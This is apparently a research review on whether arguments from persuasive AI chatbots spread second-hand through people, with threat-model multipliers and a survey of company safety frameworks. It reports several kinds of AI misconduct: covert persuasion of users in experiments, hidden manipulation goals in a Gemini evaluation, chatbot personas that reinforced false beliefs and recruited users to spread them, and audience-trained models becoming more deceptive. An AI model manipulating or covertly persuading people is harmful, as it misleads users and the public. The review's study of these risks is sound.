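| Model | Arguing for: direct | Arguing for: second-hand | Arguing against: direct | Arguing against: second-hand |
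|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | −0.03 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Second-hand messages usually had much less influence than direct ones. However, those against the policy had a significant effect with all four models, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro they had as much influence as direct messages. Over a whole run, second-hand messages against the policy accounted for about 1.5 to 5 points of movement, compared with 22 to 32 points for direct ones.

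These figures don't prove that the messages caused the movement. By design, agents closer to a persuader in the network started with views closer to that persuader's, and they may also have seen different messages. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether friends influence each other or were already similar. In the runs with one persuader, agents generally moved towards the persuader, but how far they moved had almost no consistent relationship with the number of messages they had seen, direct or second-hand. Something other than the number of messages must also have affected their views. To isolate the effect of relaying, the researchers could randomly block some of the reposts and compare the agents who would have seen them.

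The agents' measured positions often moved, but only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal. Someone who monitored only the text would have missed most of the change, as well as agents that spread a message just by liking or reposting it. This could also be useful for studying people, who may pass on an argument without saying that it persuaded them.

The simulations are most directly relevant to networks where AI agents read and repost each other's messages. They can also suggest what to measure in people, such as who passed which message to whom. We can't use them to estimate how large an indirect effect on people would be, because the researchers didn't compare the agents with people. The agents had no friendships to protect and no time away from the conversation in which to forget the argument. The simulation also prompted each agent to respond in every round, whereas the woman might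 never mention the driving charge to her friend.

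## Do people pass on what an AI has persuaded them of?

The friend will hear the chatbot's case for the driving charge only if the woman thinks it is worth repeating. She is probably more likely to mention it if the chatbot has changed her mind, though people also repeat arguments they reject. Most experiments on AI persuasion end soon after the conversation does, so they measure how much the AI influences participants, but not whether participants pass that influence on.

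### How persuasive are chatbots?

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues) reports the largest set of experiments. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 AI models. In the treatment groups, the researchers instructed the model to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and the conversation lasted nine minutes on average. People moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. The researchers estimate that combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would raise this to 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed.

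Part of this effect depends on the conversation itself. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, while talking with GPT-4o moved people by about 9. So if the woman forwards the chatbot's text, her friend may get only about two-thirds of the effect, even if she doesn't change a word. If she explains the argument in person, her friend can ask questions, but the woman has to answer them herself.

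The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Two techniques that campaigners favour, appealing to the listener's moral values and drawing out their own experiences, did worse than the simple instruction. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

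The claims also became less accurate. Overall, 81% were accurate, but for one version of GPT-4o the share fell from 78% with other prompts to 62% when the prompt asked for information. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. If the woman repeated three claims chosen at random from such a conversation, the chance that at least one was wrong would be

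1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

Inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

### Chatbots and expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of people. These included elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours, and professional canvassers, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table shows how far each group moved people's attitudes in written conversations, on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

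| Persuader | Effect in points |
|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the systems to human speed and length, the systems made about 12, and their effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of the coached debaters'.

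Most of this influence fades. In the earlier experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. If people mainly repeat arguments they currently find convincing, most retelling would happen soon after the conversation.

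### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) points out that it isn't clear when people would do this without payment, and that researchers have relied on participants' reports of their own attitudes.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. Registered voters in three American states used a custom-built chatbot for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to one of three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject without arousing suspicion. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot,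 and one of these groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study.

The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single overt conversation. The researchers also treated a question about a $1,500 monthly payment as if it were a referendum. Covert persuasion changed the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance, while the overt conversation changed it by 21 points.

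One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered any mention of a basic income. Velez and colleagues then gave everyone an economic news story and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the covert group still had not encountered a mention. The chatbot brought up a basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

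But the rarity of the covert arguments can't explain the whole difference. For people who did receive the covert chatbot's argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those whose chats had offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one.

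The experiment may overstate covert persuasion in some ways. The researchers chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to change, and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. But the experiment may also understate the effect, because they kept the chatbot's arguments restrained, and a company could train a model specifically to persuade. Even with this restraint, people in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to recommend it to a friend.

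Covert persuasion changed users' views so little that its second-hand influence through those changes would be limited. The researchers did not survey participants' friends, so the study did not measure this influence. If friends' views had shifted half as much as users' did, the effect would have been 0.017 standard deviations, and a standard comparison would need about 54,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

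The woman's conversation is also fairly unusual. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting.

### Why arguments full of facts may be hard to retell

The chain experiments suggest that what makes chatbots persuasive may also make their arguments hard to pass on. People in the chains lost most of the facts within a few relays, and there is some reason to expect personal stories to last better than statistics. The link to chatbots is an inference, because those chains didn't start with a persuasive conversation with an AI.

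In Berl and colleagues' experiment, people recalled 14% of the statements in a creation myth a few minutes after hearing it. At that rate, the woman would remember about 5 of a chatbot's 37 claims. If she told her friend all five and her friend also remembered 14%, less than one claim would reach the colleague. In practice, her friend would probably remember a larger share, since five claims are easier to remember than 37.

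However, a message can lose most of its claims and still keep most of its persuasive force. The elite debaters made only about three checkable claims per conversation before coaching, a twelfth as many as the AI systems, yet had nearly two-thirds of the AI systems' effect. Ordinary online workers had just over a third. If the woman is about as persuasive as those workers, one retelling would lose almost two-thirds of the chatbot's force. She might do better, since she has just heard a strong case and knows her friend, while the online workers wrote to strangers.

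Coaching for the debaters came closest to testing whether people can reuse an AI's arguments. In two four-hour sessions, 43 of them practised against the AI system that had beaten them. They could review their old conversations and see what it would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims, or about 4.6 per conversation. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have helped.

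Typing speed may have limited how much they wrote. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a debater could say about 240 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54. The woman could therefore fit much more of the argument into a conversation over dinner, if she remembered it. The experiments used only text, so we can't tell from them how much speaking would help.

The evidence is more direct for practical advice passed on once. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People learned about a topic from either an AI summary or ordinary web search, then wrote advice about it. According to PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, those who used AI put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. infoDOCKET's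 *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes one experiment in which 1,501 readers who didn't know how the writers had learned about the topic were less willing to follow the AI users' advice.

The pattern held even when both groups of writers had seen the same core facts. This suggests that people retell information better when they had to assemble it themselves. But the experiments compared AI with web search, so they don't show that the AI users' advice had no influence. And someone who has argued with a chatbot for ten minutes may understand its case better than someone who has only read a summary.

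People may also change the kind of argument they make. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) compared AI responses in simulated everyday conversations with popular Reddit comments on the same questions. About 69% of the AI responses appealed to logic, compared with 23% of the comments. People appealed more often to negative emotions and to the experience of non-experts. So the woman might turn a case about traffic flow into a complaint about her own journey to work.

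This wouldn't necessarily make the argument less persuasive. If she understood the chatbot's reasoning, she could rebuild it in her own words, as people did with the Linda problem.

### Are people more willing to share an argument from an AI?

People might pass on an argument because they think a chatbot is more impartial than a person. In *Receptive to AI*, Lu, Tormala and Duhachek (2025) showed people a message that contradicted their views. Everyone in an experiment read the same text, but some thought a person had written it and others thought an AI had. The abstract of this research, *How AI Sources Can Increase Openness to Opposing Views*, reports four experiments with 2,061 people in total. Participants thought the AI source was less biased, more informative and less intent on persuading them. In the third experiment, those who thought an AI had written the message were also more willing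 to share the opposing arguments and look for more information about them, according to Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion*.

This is evidence only about the AI label, because the researchers wrote the messages themselves. They also measured willingness to share, and people sometimes share an argument to criticise it. If the AI label does encourage sharing, that effect may end after the first person shares the message, because people often drop the source when they retell a story, as Altay and colleagues found.

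Other experiments suggest that the advantage depends on the setting. In *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source*, labelling a text as AI-written had no significant overall effect, and only 41.5% of readers given the label correctly identified the source. Those who noticed the label were somewhat less willing to share the text, though they may also have differed from the other readers in ways that affected sharing. Zoizner et al. (2025) found that people judged news attributed to AI as negatively as news from politically opposed sources.

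These results don't necessarily conflict with Lu and colleagues'. When someone argues against our views, we may suspect their motives, and a chatbot can seem neutral by comparison. An AI label gives less of an advantage when the alternative is a news source readers already like. Perceptions of neutrality can also change. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who were strongly warned about a chatbot's political bias rated it 0.31 standard deviations less persuasive.

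A chatbot could also affect whom people talk to. Hruschka and Appel (2026) had 1,035 people discuss their most polarised political views with chatbots that disagreed with them. People whose chatbot listened well and seemed open to their views were more willing afterwards to talk with others who held opposing opinions. If they did, the chatbot's arguments could reach people outside their usual circle. The researchers did not test whether participants had those conversations or what they said in them.

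### Can something an AI discovers last among people?

People can preserve what they learn from an AI as they pass it on several times, if they can see that it works. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025) tested this with a game in which the best strategy was to accept small early losses for larger gains later. Most people avoid early losses, so the strategy is hard to find.

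Players learned from the previous generation, choosing whose solutions to observe. In 15 groups, all the players were people. Another 15 groups also had AI players in the first generation, which had learned the best strategy through trial and error. Only one of the 600 people in the all-human groups discovered this strategy, and four others then learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 mixed groups, people learned the strategy in every later generation. In the other six, at least one person in the second generation did well, but the strategy then disappeared.

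The players could see one another's scores. In the first generation that learned from others, 90% chose to learn from an AI player, and by the last generation everyone's strategy descended from an AI player's. This resembles Henrich and Boyd's model, in which many learners imitate the most skilled person.

*How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) describes the researchers' three conditions for a strategy to spread from AI systems through people. People must find the strategy hard to discover, be able to learn it, and be able to recognise its advantage. The case for a driving charge might meet the first two conditions. It probably fails the third, because the woman's friend has no score to show whether her new opinion is better than her old one. The experiment is therefore good evidence that useful techniques can spread this way,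 but much weaker evidence about political opinions.

### Chatbot vocabulary in human speech

People also pick up words from chatbots without meaning to. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) identified words that ChatGPT used unusually often when editing text, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". They then looked for these words in 737,083 hours of podcasts, using software to leave out episodes that sounded scripted, because a script could contain wording pasted from a chatbot.

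The researchers estimated how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT by combining usage data for other words that had followed a similar trend before its release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. The rise was smaller in education and business podcasts and didn't appear in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

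An experiment with 496 people shows how this could happen. Participants played a picture-guessing game by text with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for various things, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud for an imaginary future player. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

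The podcast evidence doesn't show how many people picked up the words second-hand. Some speakers probably used ChatGPT themselves, while others may have heard "delve" from colleagues or read it in an article written with AI. Yakura and colleagues used a simulation to show that a source with many connections can influence people who have no direct contact with it.

Words are also much easier to adopt than opinions, because someone can say "meticulous" without changing their mind or risking an argument. Even so, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its expected level, after people had begun to associate it with AI and OpenAI had released models that used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed more common than expected.

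### Users who spread chatbot personas

In 2025, some people were passing on text from chatbots, often enthusiastically. Adele Lopez examined hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit, and described these people in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, an online post from September 2025. They believed that their chatbot had "awakened" as a distinct persona, and they posted its manifestos, poems and calls for AI rights. Many of the texts shared themes, especially spirals and recursion.

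Some users also posted "seeds", short prompts that other people could give to their own chatbots to produce a similar persona. Others posted "spores", longer descriptions meant to recreate a particular persona. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half worked. Seeds combine copying with transformation, because people can copy the prompt exactly while each chatbot writes something new in response. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* gives a similar account of users posting seeds they had found online.

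Lopez found almost no cases that fitted the full pattern before January 2025 and a sudden increase at the start of April. Most of the cases involved GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that was popular at the time and that OpenAI had updated on 27 March. The activity declined in August, when OpenAI withdrew the model for a few days.

This timing casts doubt on the idea that the personas spread mainly from person to person. If an update made many users' chatbots produce similar personas at about the same time, most cases would be direct effects of one model. Lopez also reports that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find that others had the same "insights". But the few full transcripts Lopez found often began with a seed from someone else, so some of the spread was probably indirect.

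The scale is also unclear. Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern, which is a good way to describe the pattern but can't show how common it is. Two thousand accounts would be about 0.001% of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users Lopez mentions. Many more people could fit the pattern without ever posting, but they would contribute little to the spread online.

Lopez calls many of the personas parasitic because they reinforce users' false beliefs and get users to spread more personas. One commenter objects that this description leaves out what the users believed. If they thought they were helping a conscious being in distress, the commenter argues, posting its messages was an understandable, if misguided, act of kindness. The commenter compares Lopez's account to describing Christianity as a text that replicates through its readers, without mentioning what Christians believe. Lopez replies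 that people can have good motives and still be harmed, and that chatbots had also encouraged an inflated sense of importance.

A later post, *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the underlying pattern of information is what spreads, and that the persona is more like a symptom. It therefore warns against judging the pattern by how kind the persona seems. The post also predicts that if selection is strong, distinct variants should have developed for different platforms and audiences by late 2026. If the personas still looked much the same, that would be evidence against strong selection, though the post adds that variants would take longer to appear if only a few people were involved.

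The episode shows that a chatbot can lead some users to keep spreading its text. But these users thought they had met a new kind of being, so we can't infer much from it about how often people would repeat an argument about traffic.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have started with an AI's persuasive message, passed it through several people and measured attitudes at the end. The closest studies each cover only part of this.

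| Study | Starting material | Who passed it on | Measured at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* | AI summaries | One person | Readers' willingness to follow advice |
| *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* | An AI's strategy for a game | Several generations of people | Players' strategies and scores |
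| Moussaïd and colleagues | Articles about triclosan | Chains of about ten people | Attitudes to risk |
| Ghafouri and Ferrara | Short texts, including arguments | 100 AI relays | Human readers' attitudes |
| *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* | A creative story task | People and AI agents | The resulting stories |

Moussaïd and colleagues' design would be the easiest to adapt. The first person in each chain could talk with a chatbot that argued for the driving charge, then discuss the charge with a second person, who would discuss it with a third. In a second set of chains, the first person would discuss the charge without having talked to the chatbot. The difference between the two sets would show what the chatbot added to an ordinary conversation. A third set, in which nobody mentioned the charge, would show whether talking about it had any effect.

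The experiment would have to be large. Suppose the chatbot moves the first person by 10 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 30, and a third of the effect remains after each relay. With a standard test and an 80% chance of detecting each effect, the researchers would need the following sample sizes.

| Listener | Effect in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| The person who talked to the chatbot | 10 | 140 |
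| First person reached through others | 3.3 | 1,300 |
| Second person reached through others | 1.1 | 11,000 |

If two-thirds of the effect survived each relay, about 700 people per group would be enough to detect it after two relays. Asking everyone's opinion both before and after the conversation would reduce the number of people needed.

These chains would still force people to discuss the charge. To find out how often people would discuss it without being told to, researchers could ask participants to name a few friends at the start, randomly choose who talks to the chatbot, and survey the friends a week later without mentioning the chatbot. They could also randomly vary whether the chatbot used many facts, one simple line of reasoning or a personal story. If the facts persuaded users most but the story persuaded their friends most, that would support the inference from the chain experiments.

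## How should threat models count influence that travels through people?

Until someone runs such an experiment, people who assess the risks of persuasive AI have to estimate its indirect effects from partial evidence. They usually do this as part of a threat model, which describes who could cause harm, how, to whom, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Indirect influence can matter to a threat model in at least three situations, and each needs its own calculation.

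**Mass influence** is an attempt to shift many people's opinions slightly, for example to win a referendum on the driving charge. The threat depends on the total change in opinion, so a threat model should include how much retelling adds to the direct effect.

**Influence through an adviser.** Suppose the mayor never uses a chatbot but her transport adviser does. The direct effect on the mayor is zero, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so we have to follow the route step by step. If the chatbot has a 30% chance of persuading the adviser, the adviser then has a 50% chance of raising the argument, and the mayor has a 40% chance of accepting it, the overall chance is

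0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%.

If five advisers use the same chatbot and each independently has a 6% chance of persuading the mayor, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94^5, or about 27%. It could be higher if the mayor mistakes five similar briefings for independent agreement, or lower if an argument that fails with one adviser tends to fail with all of them.

Some content can spread without further work from whoever wrote it. The "seed" prompts that chatbot users posted on Reddit are an example. For such content, the size of the original audience matters less than whether each person who passes it on leads, on average, to at least one more who does. If so, it can keep spreading after a company bans the account that started it.

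### A simple multiplier

To estimate mass influence, suppose that each person the message influences talks to m others, raises the matter with each of them with probability q, and passes on a share s of the effect on their own opinion. Each round of retelling then produces r times as much opinion change as the round before, where

r = m × q × s.

If r is below 1, the rounds add up to

total effect = direct effect × (1 + r + r² + …) = direct effect × 1/(1 − r).

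The numbers in the table are illustrative. Nobody appears to have measured m, q and s together for arguments that came from an AI.

| People each person talks to (m) | Chance of raising it (q) | Share passed on (s) | r | Total as a multiple of the direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 10 |
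| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.08 | No limit |

In the top row, retelling adds 18% to the direct effect, and 85% of that comes from the first round. In general, the first round contributes a fraction 1 − r of the indirect effect. Small errors in r matter far more when r is close to 1 than when it is low. Raising s from 0.5 to 0.75 quadruples the total if q is 0.4, but only raises it from 1.18 to 1.29 if q is 0.1.

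In the bottom row, each person tells 1.2 others on average, and each listener moves 90% as far as the speaker did. Each round therefore produces more total opinion change than the last, and growth stops only when there are no new people to tell. By the tenth round, about six times as many people are hearing the argument as talked to the chatbot, but each moves only 35% as far as the chatbot's users did.

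If people talk to others at random, and hearing the argument twice has no extra effect, each round reaches fewer people than the last once about 7% of the population has heard it. A standard epidemic model implies that the argument would stop spreading after reaching about 31%.

### Where the multiplier goes wrong

The woman's friends mostly know each other, so many of the people they tell will already have heard the argument. Households are an extreme case of this overlap. Nickerson found that 60% of the effect of canvassing passed to the other voter at the address. If the effect kept spreading at that rate (r = 0.6), the total would be 2.5 times the direct effect. But the second voter has nobody else in the house to tell, so the total within the household is only 1.6 times the direct effect.

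Using averages can also make r too low, because people who talk to more others may be more likely to raise the matter. Suppose half of people talk to one other person and raise the matter 5% of the time, while the other half talk to five and raise it 15% of the time. The averages are still m = 3 and q = 0.1, but people tell 0.4 others on average instead of 0.3. With s = 0.5, r is 0.2 instead of 0.15.

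The share s is unlikely to stay constant. An argument might lose half its force when the woman explains it, then most of the rest when her friend repeats it after forgetting why it was convincing. With m = 3 and q = 0.4, a constant s of 0.5 gives a total of 2.5 times the direct effect. If s drops to 0.2 after the first retelling, the total is 1.8 times. An argument that listeners can check and rebuild could keep a high s for much longer.

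The formula also assumes that the surviving message still serves its source. In practice, people may drop the conclusion, or reuse the argument for the other side, as they did with the Facebook meme about health care. If a share p of retellings reverse the message and are otherwise equally persuasive, each one cancels a retelling that still helps, and r becomes

m × q × s × (1 − 2p).

If a tenth of retellings do this, r in the bottom row falls from 1.08 to 0.86, and the total is 7.4 times the direct effect instead of unlimited. But just as many people hear some version of the message, so the drop does little to reduce the threat if the source mainly wanted to start an argument.

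Finally, people also pass on opposing messages. If messages on both sides have the same r, retelling makes both sides' effects larger without changing which is ahead. So a threat model needs to include an estimate of whether AI arguments have a higher r than the ones they compete with.

Counting influence that travels through people could change estimates of how cheap AI persuasion is. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 10,417 people, in which chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements. Including the cost of getting people's attention, the paper estimates that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning. If r were 0.15 for both, each figure would fall by 15% and chatbots would still be cheaper. But if r were 0.5 for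 a vivid advertisement and 0.15 for a chatbot's list of facts, the cost would be $50 for campaigns and $41 to $63 for chatbots, so chatbots might no longer be cheaper.

### What do companies and the EU count?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets capability levels at which the company thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. One level covers harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", and severe harm could reasonably follow. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also describes this level as being about "direct human-AI interactions".

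The resulting harm could affect people who never used the model, but the definition doesn't count changes in their beliefs. A model that persuaded its users only a little, but whose arguments then spread widely, might never reach the level. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and advises against costly security measures for it, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Influence that passes through people would probably build even more slowly, but society would also find it harder to notice, because few listeners would know the argument came from an AI.

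The company's test measures only direct effects. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, while others read cards that favoured one side. The researchers then measured changes in belief and asked participants to commit to an action or commit money. They acknowledge that the test only partly addresses manipulation of groups or societies and doesn't cover people who use a model to write material for influence campaigns.

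A test with a relay might also rank manipulative tactics differently. In the conversations about public policy, appeals to fear and guilt tended to go with less belief change and maligning other people with more, though these correlations may not be causal. But people in some transmission chains kept threatening details better than neutral ones, so a frightening argument that does badly with the person in the test could do relatively well with their friends.

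OpenAI has moved away from testing persuasion before release. In December 2023, it made persuasion one of four risk categories in its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, but it removed the category in April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI explained that it would rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

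OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with newer laws, brings back manipulation as a category. It explicitly includes influence operations and election interference, so it covers more than private conversations. But it sets no risk tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three categories. The company argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing before release. Although monitoring can find a network of fake accounts, it can't detect what the woman tells her friend over dinner.

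In the European Union, the most relevant text is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. Its definition of harmful manipulation is the broadest of the three. It covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" and doesn't require the people affected to have used the model. Manipulating the mayor would therefore count even if only her adviser had used the chatbot.

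The Code also tells companies to consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach and whether it could set off chain reactions. They have to map the pathways to harm, estimate its probability and severity, and monitor the model after release. The Code's examples of monitoring include watching public forums and social media for patterns of use.

A company could therefore include indirect effects in its assessment, but the Code does not specifically require a test that measures them. European Partnership for Democracy's *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) argues that the wording on manipulation is too abstract to act on and should name concrete threats, such as disinformation campaigns and efforts to discourage voting. Companies that signed the Code have since discussed more specific scenarios, including chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content,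 according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

### How often do influence operations reach real communities?

OpenAI's threat reports give some evidence about deliberate campaigns. The company grades many of these campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The lowest of the scale's six categories, Category One, covers activity that stays on one platform and within the community where it began. Category Three operations are on several platforms and reach several real communities, Category Four operations get into mainstream media, and Category Six operations provoke a policy response or a call for violence.

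| Operation | Report | Category | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Trolling Stone" | February 2026 | Low end of Four | Some articles on Argentine news sites |
| "Data Center Bandwagon" | June 2026 | One | No sign of real audiences |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | June 2026 | One | No sign of real audiences |
| International Burke Institute | August 2026 | Low end of Three | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |

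The two June operations probably came from China. According to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), one tried to exploit existing anger about data centres and electricity prices, but OpenAI found no meaningful breakout. Tom's Hardware reports that this operation was rated Category One, and OpenAI gave the other the same rating. OpenAI has a commercial interest in the dispute over data centres, but that gives it little reason to play down a campaign against them.

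OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a more elaborate effort. The operators used ChatGPT to promote a supposed think tank. Most of the research on its website was copied from elsewhere on the internet, including 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked. Most of the social media posts had few views, but the Telegram channels did better.

An operation can get a high rating without a large audience. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the operation's Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions, but it reached Category Four because regional news outlets seem to have published some of its articles. The same report describes a Russian operation that did little on social media but placed long articles on African news websites,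 many under the name of an academic who apparently doesn't exist.

In both operations, the most successful relay was an editor rather than a crowd of ordinary users. Some operators also seek out people who already have an audience. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a deliberate use of the two-step flow, in which accounts with invented American and Chinese-immigrant personas encouraged an influencer who was criticising the United States. A threat model that assumes an average of three listeners per person would badly underestimate the effect of persuading someone with 50,000 followers.

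We can't use these cases to estimate what share of AI-assisted operations succeed, because OpenAI sees mainly its own users, chooses which cases to publish, and may miss the most skilful operators. Effort is also a poor measure of reach. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports on a programme with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, but those numbers don't show how many real people repeated its messages. The Breakout Scale records where content appears, so it misses private conversations and doesn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed.

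### Models trained to win audiences

Most of these operators used ordinary chatbots to write posts. Someone could instead train a model on audiences' reactions. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with simulated customers, voters and social media users. Training made the models more successful with all three audiences, but also more misleading, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% while disinformation rose by 188.6%.

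The audiences were AI systems playing people, so the experiment doesn't show how much real people would believe or share. But it does show that a company could unintentionally make a model more deceptive just by rewarding popularity.

The effect of such training on r depends on what the training rewards. A model that learns to write shareable posts, perhaps by using angry wording, might double the chance that people pass them on (q) but halve the fraction of the effect that survives (s). Then r, and therefore the total effect on opinion, would stay the same, but twice as many people would hear the message at the first relay.

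A test of the original model would miss all of this. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's 2025 framework because it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

### Are indirect effects too small to matter?

There are good reasons to leave indirect effects out of estimates of mass influence. Few conversations with chatbots are about politics, many people avoid the subject with friends, and most of a chatbot's effect fades within months. An r of 0.15 may be too high for an argument about a driving charge. Adding 18% to the total also makes little difference when the direct effect can differ tenfold, as it did between open and covert persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment.

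A test of single conversations can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model moves its users by 10 points and has an r of 0.1, while another moves them by 8 points and has an r of 0.4. The test would rank the first as more dangerous, but the second has the larger total effect, at 13.3 points per user compared with 11.1. This could happen if the first model relied on many facts that people forget and the second on one simple argument that they can repeat.

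Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots are not yet a substantial threat to democracy, largely because it is hard to get many voters to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Friends may also solve this problem by passing the chatbot's arguments on. When the woman raises the driving charge at dinner, her friend hears the argument without anyone paying for the friend's attention.

A popular chatbot could also give many people the same argument at once. The colleague might then hear it from three friends who each talked to the chatbot, and take this as a sign that sensible people agree. The multiplier is based on a constant effect per conversation, so it would leave out any added effect from repetition.

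For mass influence, the case for a small addition currently seems stronger. An r close to 1 requires people to raise an argument often and pass on most of its force, and there is little evidence that they do both with political arguments. A sensible threat model might use an addition of 10% to 50% as its main range and treat runaway growth as an unlikely case to watch for. This reasoning doesn't apply to the mayor, because her adviser needs to repeat the argument only once, to one person, and doing so is part of the adviser's job.

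### Which defences survive a retelling?

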